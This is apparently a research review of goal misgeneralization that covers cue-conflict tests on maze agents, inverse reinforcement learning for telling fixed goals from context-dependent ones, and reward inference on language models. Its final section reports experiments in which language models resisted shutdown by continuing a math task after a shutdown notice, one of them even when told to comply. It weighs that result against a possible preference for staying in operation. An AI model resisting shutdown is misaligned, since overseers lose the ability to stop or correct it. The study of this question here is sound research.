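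The channels do not explain all of the agents' choices. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well as color. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only one channel shows the line. They expected no misgeneralization, but when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each. They do not explain this result.

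These are all differences between agents, so they do not show that any one agent switches goals. They do mean that a result from one network may not hold after retraining with another seed. Some outcomes are also rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. If such agents occur once in 512 training runs, a study of 100 agents has about an 18 percent chance of including one.

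The tests with textured backgrounds could also help separate the two hypotheses within a single agent. Several agents were competent but showed no overall preference between the gem and the red line. They may have been indifferent, or preferred the gem on some textures and the line on others. Sorting each agent's 1,000 test levels by texture would show whether its choice reverses, without new training. Since a texture can hide an object in one channel, only reversals on textures that leave both objects visible would count as evidence for a mapping.

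### A consistency check with three goals

One ranking always fits a single conflict between two goals. With three goals, the experimenter can test all three pairs, and the results can contradict each other. In the score model, the differences in value add up along a chain of goals, so the odds multiply. Suppose an agent chooses A over B in 80 percent of trials, which is odds of 4 to 1, and B over C in 70 percent, which is odds of 7 to 3. The predicted odds of choosing A over C are

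4 × 7/3 ≈ 9.3

or about 90 percent. With 100 trials for each of the first two pairs, sampling error gives this prediction a range of roughly 83 to 95 percent. If the agent in fact chooses A over C in 40 percent of trials, one score per object cannot be right. The agent favors A over B, B over C, and C over A, which no single ranking allows.

An observed 75 percent would be a milder failure, because object A would still come out ahead. A single ranking would fit, and only the predicted size of the preference would be wrong. Accidental contact alone can cause this. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, an agent that firmly ranks A above B and B above C would reach the preferred object first about 80 percent of the time in every pair, including A against C, where the score model predicts 94 percent.

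A rule that depends on context can produce the same three figures. Suppose an agent ranks the goals A, B, C in 80 percent of mazes and C, B, A in the other 20 percent, which share some feature. It will choose A over B, B over C, and A over C in 80 percent of mazes each. The single ranking A, B, C would predict the more frequent choice in every pair, even though the agent reverses its preferences in a fifth of the mazes. To separate this rule from accidental contact, the experimenter can keep only the mazes where neither object lies on the way to the other. If accidental contact caused the minority choices, they should disappear.

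A clear cycle can appear even without a context-to-goal mapping. An agent with a goal mixture that follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, regardless of context, chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in two-thirds of trials. Averaging over three agents, each with a different one of these rankings fixed, gives the same figures. The experimenter therefore has to test one network at a time and, if its preferences form a cycle, find out whether any feature of the maze predicts which ranking it uses. Among their 512 agents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed one with a slight cycle among three colors, but the shares were between 45 and 50 percent and they attributed it to chance.

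### One score per object in 276 conflicts

Brown and Young ran this kind of check on a much larger set of objects. Their main analysis covers 108 agents in 8 × 8 mazes. Twelve agents each learned to reach a different object, one for every combination of three colors and four shapes. The other 96 started as copies of these and then trained on a second goal. Another 190 agents, whose training included distractors (objects that earned no reward), bring the total to 298. For the tests, Brown and Young added one new color and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent for 100 episodes on each pair.

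Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it would reach more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, averaged over all agents. This figure excludes pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points.

Such accuracy supports a stable ranking within each agent. An object's score comes from its conflicts with some objects and predicts the outcome of its conflicts with others. If the pairing often changed what the agent was pursuing, the scores would predict new pairs poorly. This also partly answers the objection that the conflict is itself a cue, since many different conflicts fit roughly the same ranking. However, every test put two objects in view. The agents trained with distractors had already seen two objects at once, so comparing their accuracy with that of the other agents would show whether the novelty of the scene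 matters.

The experiment does not yet test agents across contexts, because the maze walls were always black and only the objects and the random layout changed. An agent that ranks crosses above rings between black walls, but rings above crosses between brown ones, would have passed. To look for such a rule, Brown and Young could repeat a sample of the pairs with brown walls and use the old scores to predict the new choices. If the old scores' accuracy fell to 60 percent while scores fitted to the brown mazes reached 90 percent, the agents would have a stable but different ranking in each setting, as expected if context determines the goal. Brown and Young would still have to check that the brown walls did not make some objects harder to see.

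#### The unexplained tenth

Chance must account for some of the wrong predictions. An agent that is indifferent between two objects, and reaches one of them in all 100 episodes, will show a gap of at least 10 points about 37 percent of the time. No score can predict the direction of such a gap better than a coin toss. The agents did not pursue most objects, so many episodes ended with neither object reached, leaving fewer choices to count. If an indifferent agent reached an object in only 20 episodes, it would show a gap that large 82 percent of the time.

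Another of Brown and Young's results suggests that chance is not the whole explanation. They fitted one score per object to each agent's choices, counting "neither object" as a third outcome. The remaining mismatch averaged 0.092 in KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Sampling error over 100 episodes would leave only about 0.01, so one score per object does not fully account for the choices. The mismatch may mostly concern how often the agents reach neither object, which would not affect their ranking of the objects, or some of it may arise because their preferences depend on context. Running the worst-predicted pairs again in new mazes would show which errors recur, and sorting those mazes by their features could show why.

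#### Features and earlier goals

Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with a given feature to see which parts of a training goal carried over to new objects. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the color of the walls, had the weakest. Shape generally mattered more than color, but there were exceptions. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

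They also fitted a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. In this model, training on a goal raises the value of that object and of others in proportion to their similarity to it. The fitted similarities give these values, as a share of the training goal's own value, if all values start at zero:

| Training goal | Same shape, different color | Same color, different shape |
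|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 63 percent | Red ring: 25 percent |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 42 percent | Red ring: 47 percent |

Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued the shared feature more and the second goal's new feature less. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young's model predicted the preferred object correctly in 79 percent of pairs, compared with 72 percent for a version that ignored the first training stage.

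An agent with two training goals may value both under a single fixed objective rather than have a rule for switching between them. Most of the agents in the main analysis had two training stages, and a constant value for each object describes the full set of agents fairly well.

Each training history has only one agent, trained with one seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed can reverse a preference, so the red-diamond agent's preference for red may not recur after retraining. Averages over many training histories are more reliable. Having only one seed matters less when testing whether a given network has a stable ranking, because the scores describe one network at a time.

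### Why color won in one maze and shape in another

Langosco and colleagues' agent usually followed color, while Brown and Young's agents more often followed shape. One likely reason is object size. The original mazes had up to 25 × 25 squares, and after the image was shrunk, a visible line or gem could cover as few as one to four pixels, too few to show much shape. Brown and Young drew each object in a square 16 pixels wide.

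The color channels may matter too. A yellow goal on a black background appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can use either one to detect it. Brown and Young's agents never had that choice, because their red and blue goals each use a single channel. The walls of their mazes are black, so the floor cannot be. If the floor is white, red and blue objects both appear dark in the green channel. An agent that relied on this channel could recognize a cross in either color but could not tell the two colors apart, so it would seem to prefer shape. But a red line on Ramanauskas and Şimşek's black backgrounds does not appear in the green channel.

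Brown and Young attribute the importance of shape to their convolutional networks, which scan images for local patterns. The networks in the gem-and-line tests were also convolutional, so convolution cannot be the only cause of the difference. Training Brown and Young's agents on yellow goals, once with a white floor and once with a black one, would show how much the channels matter.

### Winning a conflict and being needed

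Image recognition research has a similar problem. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced a test using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks tended to name the texture, while people tended to name the shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network may favor one feature in a conflict only because that feature is more noticeable, and may depend more on another feature in ordinary images. In the conflict images, the texture filled the background as well as the object, and it included some color and local shape.

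Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. These are their results for ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, with basic training:

| Suppressed feature | Method | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Color | Convert the image to gray | 92 percent |
| Overall shape | Shuffle a 3 × 3 grid of patches | 83 percent |
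| Texture | Smooth the surfaces | 80 percent |
| Local shape | Shuffle a 6 × 6 grid of patches | 28 percent |

They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, although better training greatly reduced this reliance. The comparison is somewhat biased toward that conclusion because, by their own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. They acknowledge that suppression is never complete and that shuffling adds artificial edges, which may themselves affect the network. But the main point does not depend on the exact figures. A conflict test shows which feature takes priority when two disagree, not how much the network needs that feature otherwise.

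For the maze agents, suppressing a feature means running some trials with only a red line, which has the right shape but the wrong color, and others with only a yellow gem, which has the right color but the wrong shape. If the agent reaches a lone red line as quickly as a yellow line, it can recognize a line without the color, and its choice of the gem in a conflict reflects a real preference. If it wanders past the lone red line, it may not detect the line or may detect it but not treat it as a goal, and either way, its choice of the gem is weak evidence that color outranks shape in its goal.

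Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticize the usual way of scoring conflicts, which divides the choices for one feature by the choices for either. A network that recognizes the shape in 8 percent of images and the texture in 2 percent gets the same score as one that manages 80 and 20 percent. Similarly, an agent that reaches the gem in 8 episodes, the line in 2 and nothing in the other 90 would seem to prefer the gem 80 percent of the time, when its main problem is incompetence or a lack of interest in both. Experimenters should therefore report three shares, one for each goal and one for neither. Kim and colleagues found that the share for neither can be large. Standard convolutional networks choosing from their full set of labels correctly named the shape in only 4 percent of the conflict images and the texture in 21 percent.

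Experimenters can also repeat the one-object trials under different neutral cues. Suppose an agent goes to a lone red line when the floor is brown but ignores it when the floor is gray, although it can see and reach the line equally well on both. Its pursuit of lines then depends on the floor color. The novelty of having to choose between two objects can't explain the difference, because the maze contains only one.

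## Inferring goals from test trajectories

Counting which goal an agent reaches leaves out what the agent does on the way. If it walks ten squares toward a gem before turning back for a coin, the detour is evidence about what it was pursuing. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the whole trajectory to estimate what the agent values, taking walls and distances into account. Researchers can therefore use it to test a fixed objective, a context-to-goal mapping and a goal mixture against the same recorded episodes.

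### From a reward to a probability

IRL needs a rule that turns a reward into a probability for each trajectory. The usual choice is the maximum-entropy model:

p(τ | R) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ_τ′ exp(R(τ′))

Here R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ, and the sum covers every trajectory the agent could have taken. If three routes through a maze earn rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the agent takes them about 71, 26 and 3.5 percent of the time. Each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. With only two routes, the formula reduces to the score model's logistic function.

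Doubling all three rewards raises the best route's share from 71 to 88 percent. The size of the rewards therefore reflects both what the agent prefers and how consistently it acts on those preferences. When actions have uncertain outcomes, researchers usually apply the exponential to each action's expected return, so that they don't mistake a lucky outcome for a deliberate choice.

IRL then searches for the reward that makes the observed trajectories most probable. Bayesian IRL instead starts with a prior over rewards and calculates how plausible each one is given the observations. A wide spread of plausible rewards means that the observer doesn't yet know which reward is right, not that the agent has several goals.

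Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) draw the same distinction in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and point out that most IRL methods, including Bayesian ones, assume the agent has one definite reward. Their method lets the reward for each action vary at random. This is only loosely like a goal mixture, because an agent with a goal mixture normally keeps one goal for a whole episode, whereas their model draws a new reward at every step.

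### Three models of the same episodes

Let τ_i be the trajectory in episode i and c_i its context. The three explanations give different formulas for the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to all the observed episodes together. A value closer to zero means a better fit.

| Model | Log-likelihood | What the observer estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective | Σ_i log p(τ_i \| R, c_i) | One reward R |
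| Mapping | Σ_i log p(τ_i \| R_c, c_i), with c = c_i | A reward R_c for each context |
| Goal mixture | Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p(τ_i \| R_k, c_i) | Several rewards R_k, and a constant share w_k for each |

The context appears in all three formulas because it can include the maze layout, which affects how an agent moves whatever its goal is. The reward itself can change with context only in the mapping model.

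The mapping model can always fit the data at least as well as the fixed-objective model, because it can use the same reward in every context. For a fair comparison, the experimenter should therefore fit both models to some episodes and compare their log-likelihoods on others. The held-out episodes should also differ in context. For example, the experimenter could use half of the maze layouts to estimate one reward for blue walls and one for green, then predict the agent's behavior in the remaining layouts.

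#### An invented example

Suppose an agent chooses between goals A and B in 100 episodes in each of two contexts. It goes to A 90 times in one and 20 times in the other. Both goals are always equally far away, so a fixed objective predicts the same rate of choosing A in both contexts. The best shared rate is 110 out of 200, or 55 percent, with a log-likelihood of

110 ln 0.55 + 90 ln 0.45 ≈ −137.6

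Separate rates of 90 and 20 percent give

90 ln 0.9 + 10 ln 0.1 + 20 ln 0.2 + 80 ln 0.8 ≈ −82.5

Estimating the extra rate improves the log-likelihood by about 55. If the context made no difference, the average improvement would be only about 0.5. A common penalty for each extra estimated parameter, used in the Bayesian information criterion, is half the natural logarithm of the number of episodes, here ½ ln 200 ≈ 2.6.

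Held-out episodes lead to the same conclusion without a penalty. Suppose the agent went to A in 47 of the first 50 episodes in one context and 8 of the first 50 in the other, then in 43 and 12 of the last 50. Rates estimated from the first half predict the second half with a log-likelihood of −51.0 if each context has its own rate and −68.8 if both share one. The separate rates, 94 and 16 percent, were too extreme but still predicted the second half much better.

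A goal mixture fits the choices no better than the shared rate here, because its probability of pursuing A is also the same in both contexts. To distinguish a mixture from a fixed objective that values both goals, the experimenter has to change the distances to the goals, because a mixture's choices do not depend on them.

#### The same counts from one goal

Suppose that A was 36 steps farther away than B in the second context. An agent with v(A) − v(B) = 2.2 and a penalty of 0.1 per step would choose A with probability σ(2.2), or 90 percent, when the distances are equal. When A is 36 steps farther away, that probability falls to σ(2.2 − 3.6), or about 20 percent. A single constant reward therefore reproduces both counts and has the same log-likelihood, −82.5. It also has two estimated parameters, the difference in value and the penalty per step, so penalizing complexity cannot break the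 tie.

New episodes can distinguish a fixed objective from a context-to-goal mapping if the experimenter places A and B at equal distances and keeps everything else about the second context the same. The fixed objective predicts that the agent will choose A in 90 of 100 episodes, while a mapping that ignores distance predicts 20. If the agent chooses A 88 times, the log-likelihoods are −36.9 for the fixed objective and −144.3 for the mapping.

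The original analysis mistakenly fit choice rates instead of rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would have accounted for the longer path, because it calculates how an agent with a given reward would move through each actual maze. But that calculation usually assumes the agent knows the maze, so a mistaken belief about the maze could still distort the reward estimate.

### Goal-directed or merely reacting

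All three models assume that the agent is pursuing a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tests that assumption by comparing two kinds of description. A device is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, and an agent is a system that acts to achieve some goal. Its borderline example is a thermostat, which can be described about equally well as a device ("if it is too cold, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the room near the set temperature").

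In their test, a triangle moves around a grid containing four colored balloons. Under the device model, the triangle's next move depends on its previous move and the type of square in front of it. Four possible moves and six types of square make 24 situations, and the model averages over all the ways of responding to them. Under the agent model, the triangle's goal is to reach one of the balloons. It makes a best move toward that balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the model averages over the four balloons and all values of ε.

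The average over ε gives a simple formula for the probability of a path of T moves toward a particular goal. If exactly one move is best at every step and the agent makes T⁺ of these best moves, the probability is

(1/3)^(T − T⁺) / ( (T + 1) · C(T, T⁺) )

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose which moves were best. Ten perfect moves have a probability of 1 in 11, and nine perfect moves and one mistake have a probability of 1 in 330. For comparison, any particular sequence of ten random moves has a probability of about 1 in a million. The formula can therefore recognize an agent that makes occasional mistakes.

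Orseau and colleagues scripted several paths and calculated the negative log-likelihood of each under both models. Lower numbers mean a better fit:

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

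With equal prior probabilities, the probability that a system is an agent, given its trajectory, is p_agt/(p_agt + p_dev), where p_agt and p_dev are the probabilities of that trajectory if the system is an agent or a device. The roundabout path to the balloon still counts as an agent's, because a purely reactive rule would be unlikely to get through the maze.

#### The test applied to goal misgeneralization

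Langosco and colleagues based their formula for goal misgeneralization on this test and checked it on four types of path in a 20 × 20 grid:

| Type of path | Agent, −log p | Device, −log p | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: walks to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: walks to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
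| Robust: walks to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Incompetence: moves at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The researchers generated these paths with a script for each type, not with trained networks, and designed the misgeneralizing script to match the behavior of their maze networks. The table therefore shows that the formula sorts known cases correctly, but not that it would do so with the less regular behavior of a real network.

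The misgeneralizing and robust paths get the same score because both lead competently to a goal. To tell them apart, the observer needs the posterior over goals, meaning how plausible each reward is given the observed episodes. Over several episodes, the posterior should concentrate on the goal's old location for the misgeneralizing policy and on the goal itself for the robust policy.

This works only if the candidate rewards include one for reaching the goal wherever it is. Langosco and colleagues added that reward to a list that had one reward for each accessible square. Without it, the robust policy would seem to be pursuing a different square in every episode. In a grid of 400 squares, specifying a new square subtracts ln 400 ≈ 6 from the log-likelihood each time, or about 60 over ten episodes. Specifying the reward for reaching the movable goal subtracts about 6 once. If the list omits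 something the agent can see, a fixed goal may therefore look like a context-to-goal mapping.

### Adding the mapping to the test

The test can distinguish goal pursuit from incompetence, but not a fixed wrong goal from a wrong mapping, because it assigns a single reward to each trajectory and doesn't link the rewards across episodes. An agent that goes to the coin when the walls are blue and to the gem when they are green would be classified as pursuing a goal in both kinds of episode.

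Requiring one goal throughout a trajectory can lead to a worse mistake, classifying a competent system with two goals as one with none. Orseau and colleagues scripted a path that starts toward one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. The path's negative log-likelihood was 92.1 under the single-goal agent model and 64.5 under the device model, which has no goal, so the test would have classified the system as a device.

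They fixed this with a switching prior, which lets the agent change its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The negative log-likelihood then fell to 30.3, far better than the device's. For an agent that never changes its goal, the switching prior adds at most ln(t + 1) to the negative log-likelihood, or about 4.6 after 100 steps. However, the prior allows a switch at any time, regardless of what happens in the environment, so it can show that an agent changed goals but not that a cue caused the change. Langosco and colleagues left the switching prior out of their version.

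The same calculation can test a mapping if the goal may change with the context instead of with time. Imagine 20 episodes in which an agent goes to a coin all ten times with blue walls and to a gem all ten times with green walls. Both objects are equally far away. Suppose each path has a probability of 0.05 if the agent wanted the object it reached, and 0.00001 if it wanted the other. Averaging each model over its unknown goals gives these results:

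| Model | Log-probability of all 20 paths |
|---|---|
| One goal throughout | −145.1 |
| Goal mixture, with an unknown share for each goal | −75.1 |
| One goal for each wall color | −61.3 |

After only 20 episodes, the mapping beats the mixture by 13.8 nats, or odds of nearly a million to one. The mixture model can explain why the agent pursues both objects, but under that model the perfect match between the agent's choice of object and the wall color would be a coincidence.

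"One goal throughout" doesn't adequately represent the fixed-objective hypothesis, though, because a single reward can assign value to both the coin and the gem. If it values them equally, the agent chooses each half the time and the log-probability is about −73.8. Orseau and colleagues' rewards each assign value to a single balloon, and Langosco and colleagues' rewards each assign value to a single location. Both lists would need rewards for combinations of objects to test a fixed objective fairly. The comparison should also keep the device model and give it access to the wall color. Otherwise, a mapping could fit best merely because it was the only model with access to the cue.

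### When nobody has labeled the contexts

If the experimenter doesn't know which cue matters, IRL for several intentions can first sort the episodes by goal. The standard way to fit such a mixture is to start with a guess at each reward, then alternate between two steps until the rewards stop changing. In the first step, the experimenter calculates the probability that each reward produced each episode. For example, if two rewards are equally common and an episode has a probability of 0.02 under one and 0.005 under the other, it belongs to the first with probability 80 percent. In the second step, the experimenter estimates each reward again, weighting every episode by its probability of belonging to that reward.

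The result is a goal mixture and a label for each episode. In the earlier example with equal distances, about 110 episodes would be labeled A and 90 labeled B. Of the episodes labeled A, 82 percent would come from the first context, compared with 11 percent of those labeled B. If the mixture were the same in both contexts, both figures would be about 50 percent. The observer can test whether any recorded feature of the levels predicts these labels, much as Mini and colleagues did for the places their maze network reached.

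This procedure has two weaknesses. Adding rewards never worsens the fit to the same episodes, so the observer must choose the number of rewards by testing on new episodes. The procedure can also split one constant reward into several. For example, if an agent values both coin and gem and goes to whichever is closer, the procedure can give different labels to its coin episodes and its gem episodes.

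### Learning the rule itself

A separate reward for each context cannot predict anything about a context that the observer hasn't seen. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, solve this by estimating the rule that turns a context into a reward. In the simplest version, the reward is

R_c(s) = cᵀW φ(s)

where c is a list of numbers describing the context, φ(s) lists the features of state s, and the matrix W contains the weight of each feature in each basic context. In their driving simulator, for example, the features are speed, leaving the road and colliding with another car. The weights for an ambulance would favor speed and tolerate leaving the road, while those for a bus would put safety first.

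To estimate W, the method finds the best policy under the current weights and measures how much more reward it would earn than the observed expert under those weights. It then adjusts W to shrink this gap, averaged over contexts. If the gap reaches zero, the expert's behavior is optimal under the estimated reward in every context. Setting all the weights to zero would also close the gap, so the algorithm rescales W after each step to prevent this.

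Belogolovsky and colleagues tested the method on contexts that they hadn't used to fit it. In the driving simulator, the estimated rewards produced driving that was nearly as good as the expert's. The method did similarly well in a simulator of sepsis treatment, built from hospital records, where the context was a patient's age and other fixed characteristics. It needed only one recorded treatment per patient. A network trained to copy the expert's actions, rather than estimate rewards, matched those actions almost perfectly for the patients in its training data, but did poorly with new patients until it had far more data.

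In the sepsis simulator, policies based on the estimated rewards performed nearly as well as the expert but often chose different actions. Several actions can be equally good, so the share of matching actions is a poor measure of whether an estimated reward is right. Orseau and colleagues' full formula avoids this problem by dividing the probability equally among all the best actions.

The researchers gave the simulated experts a context-dependent reward, so the results show that the method can recover a mapping that exists. They don't test whether it can detect the absence of one, but the model makes that test easy to add. Belogolovsky and colleagues describe each context as a blend of basic contexts, with shares that add up to 1. If every row of W is the same, the reward is therefore the same in every context, which is the fixed-objective hypothesis. An experimenter can estimate W with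 and without requiring identical rows, then compare the predictions in new contexts.

Some new contexts make the comparison more informative than others. Suppose the coin is worth 2 more than the gem with blue walls and 1 less with green walls. The agent then chooses the coin 88 percent of the time with blue walls and 27 percent with green. A fixed objective fitted to equal numbers of both predicts 58 percent for any wall color. For walls halfway between blue and green, the linear mapping predicts 62 percent, so a test there would barely distinguish the two. For three-quarters blue walls it predicts 78 percent, and 100 episodes would usually be enough to tell 78 from 58. Modeling an agent that switches abruptly at some shade would require a nonlinear rule, which Belogolovsky and colleagues estimate with a neural network.

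They also tried making the context part of the state and running ordinary IRL. This rewrites the mapping as a single reward R(c, s) that expresses the same preferences. In a grid of 12 squares, the running time of this approach grew with the number of contexts, while the contextual method's stayed constant. That is a practical reason to keep the context separate, but not evidence that an agent does so.

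### Rewards inferred from language models

Researchers have applied IRL to language models mainly to recover what a model learned during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model scores a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgment, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The IRL studies usually compare the trained model's answers with an earlier version's answers to the same prompts, and look for a reward that favors the trained model's answers.

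In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text, and then studied them. They represented each text by a language model's internal activations and estimated a reward as a weighted sum of those activations. In the fitting, the penalty for scoring the toxic text of a pair higher was twice the credit for scoring the other text higher.

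Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used a Bayesian version on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The probability that the trained model's answer o⁺ is better than the earlier model's answer o⁻ is

P(o⁺ over o⁻) = σ( α θᵀ(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)) )

where φ turns a text into a list of numbers, θ holds their weights and α sets how sharply the preference depends on them. This is the score model again, with texts in place of goals. The main accuracy figures are:

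| Study | What the inferred reward had to do | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Tell toxic from non-toxic sentences | Pythia, 70 million parameters | 84 percent |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | The same | Pythia, 410 million parameters | 89 percent |
| Bou and colleagues | Prefer the answer of the model trained to be helpful | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 72.5 percent |
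| Bou and colleagues | The same | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 72.9 percent |

After a poor training run, the reward that Joselowitz and colleagues extracted from the smaller Pythia model did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Bou and colleagues' inferred scores for toxic and non-toxic text differed by 1.3 standard deviations for the 1-billion-parameter model and 1.8 for the larger one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random toxic text would score below a random non-toxic one about 83 percent of the time for the 1-billion-parameter model and 90 percent for the larger one.

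High accuracy doesn't mean IRL has found the model's own reward. The rewards Joselowitz and colleagues extracted agreed with the toxicity labels slightly better than the reward used in training did, so they can't be exact copies of it. The researchers also saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. For the smaller model, eight of these rewards performed similarly well but distributed their scores differently, with some mainly rewarding harmless text and others mainly penalizing toxic text.

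Both groups then used an inferred reward to train the original model again. With the smaller Pythia model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4 percent to 6.2 percent, about as far as with the original reward. Bou and colleagues had similar success after fitting their reward in five rounds, but the reward from the first round alone made the model produce broken, repetitive text that avoided toxic words. Retraining is therefore a stricter test than accuracy, but it doesn't show how the original model behaves in unfamiliar contexts, because different rewards can have the same average effect.

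#### A fixed objective by assumption

In both studies, the reward depends only on the answer. The prompt affects which answers the models produce, but not how the reward scores them. The method therefore assumes a single reward for all contexts, so a good fit is not evidence that the models have a fixed goal rather than a context-to-goal mapping.

Bou and colleagues update their estimate of θ in rounds, and say that a posterior that widens after new data indicates conflicting evidence or a badly specified reward. The posterior narrowed every time in their experiments, but that doesn't rule out either problem. In a model of this form, each comparison can only narrow the best Gaussian estimate of θ, even if the data are contradictory, because the logarithm of the logistic function curves downward everywhere.

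In the example with 90 and 20 choices of A, the estimated log-odds of choosing A after the first context are 2.2, with a standard error of 0.33. After both contexts, the estimate is 0.2 and the standard error has shrunk to 0.14, even though the shared rate is wrong for both contexts. To detect a change of reward, an auditor should check how well the reward inferred from one group of prompts predicts choices in another.

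*Learning from Failures* (2025) describes a version of IRL that concentrates on pairs of answers that an inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and reports that it reduces toxicity better than standard IRL. Sorting those pairs by prompt would show whether they cluster in certain contexts, as they should if the model's goal changes there. *IR$^3$* (2026) reconstructs a reward from similar pairs and breaks it down into interpretable features to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. Comparing those features across groups of prompts could show what changes between them. However, any method that compares a model with an earlier version mostly recovers what the additional training changed, so it may miss a goal that both versions share.

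None of these studies fits all three models (one reward, a reward for each context and a context-free mixture) to a documented case of goal misgeneralization. For language models, a modest extension of Bou and colleagues' method would allow the comparison. The auditor would estimate one θ for all prompts, a separate θ for each group of prompts, and a mixture of several θs, then compare how well each model predicts behavior on new prompts. Because θ has 2,048 weights, a separate estimate for every group could easily fit noise, so each group's weights should start from the shared ones and change only as far as the data support.

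The auditor also has to group prompts carefully, because what makes a good answer depends on the question. A model that is brief when someone asks for the time and thorough when someone asks for legal advice may have the single goal of being helpful. If the auditor groups prompts by subject, separate rewards could predict the model's behavior better than a single reward even if the model has only one goal. A fairer comparison would put the same questions in every group and vary only a neutral cue, such as the user's name or the date at the top of the prompt.

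## Tests on language models

A language model's prompt usually states its goal, whereas a CoinRun agent is never told its goal. The prompt can also contain a developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), files, and the output of programs the model has run. The model has to work out which of these set its goal and which take priority, so misreading the context is an ordinary way for it to fail. Gopher's redundant questions and the household agents that acted on the wrong one of two goals may both be failures of this kind. A fixed wrong objective would have to come from training and persist regardless of the instructions in the prompt.

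Instructions are meant to affect a language model's goal, so a model that changes its goal to match a rewritten instruction is working as intended. If the model keeps its old goal, it may have a fixed objective, or it may be taking its goal from another part of the prompt. If its goal changes when only something irrelevant has changed, that is evidence of a wrong context-to-goal mapping.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

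Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen language models a list of math problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, the model got a message that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as shutdown resistance if the model still answered later problems.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes tests in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the user prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and fell to 2 percent when shutdown was given priority over every other instruction.

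In a re-test, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind also told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request problems as before. According to Thorstad, this eliminated the resistance, which stayed at zero when the prompt added that a more capable system would replace the model. Grok 4 was not one of the three.

Three explanations predict different results in experiments like these:

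| Change to the experiment | Fixed goal of staying in operation | Fixed goal of finishing the task | Misjudged priority between instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt puts shutdown above the task | Keeps resisting | Keeps resisting | Complies |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Keeps resisting | Complies | Complies |
| The prompt adds that the model will be erased | Resists more | No change | No change |

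Most of the evidence favors a misjudged priority. A model with a strong fixed goal of either kind would not give it up because of one more sentence in the prompt. The re-tested models also complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems. Grok 4's 72 percent is harder to explain as a reasonable reading of unclear instructions, since the prompt had already told it to comply. But the fall to 2 percent suggests that it also misjudged which instruction had priority.

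A weak fixed preference for staying in operation could still exist. In the score model, such a preference adds the same amount to the log-odds of resisting under every wording, so comparing wordings cannot reveal it. Suppose the threat of erasure adds 2 to the log-odds. If a model resists in 72 percent of runs without the threat, the threat raises that to 95 percent, which is easy to detect. If it resists in one run in 10,000, the threat raises that only to about seven in 10,000, and 1,000 runs would probably show at most one or two cases. The re-test added the threat only where clear instructions had already brought resistance to zero. A more sensitive test would add the threat under a wording that the model disobeys about half the time.

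### Shutdown requests on 2026 models

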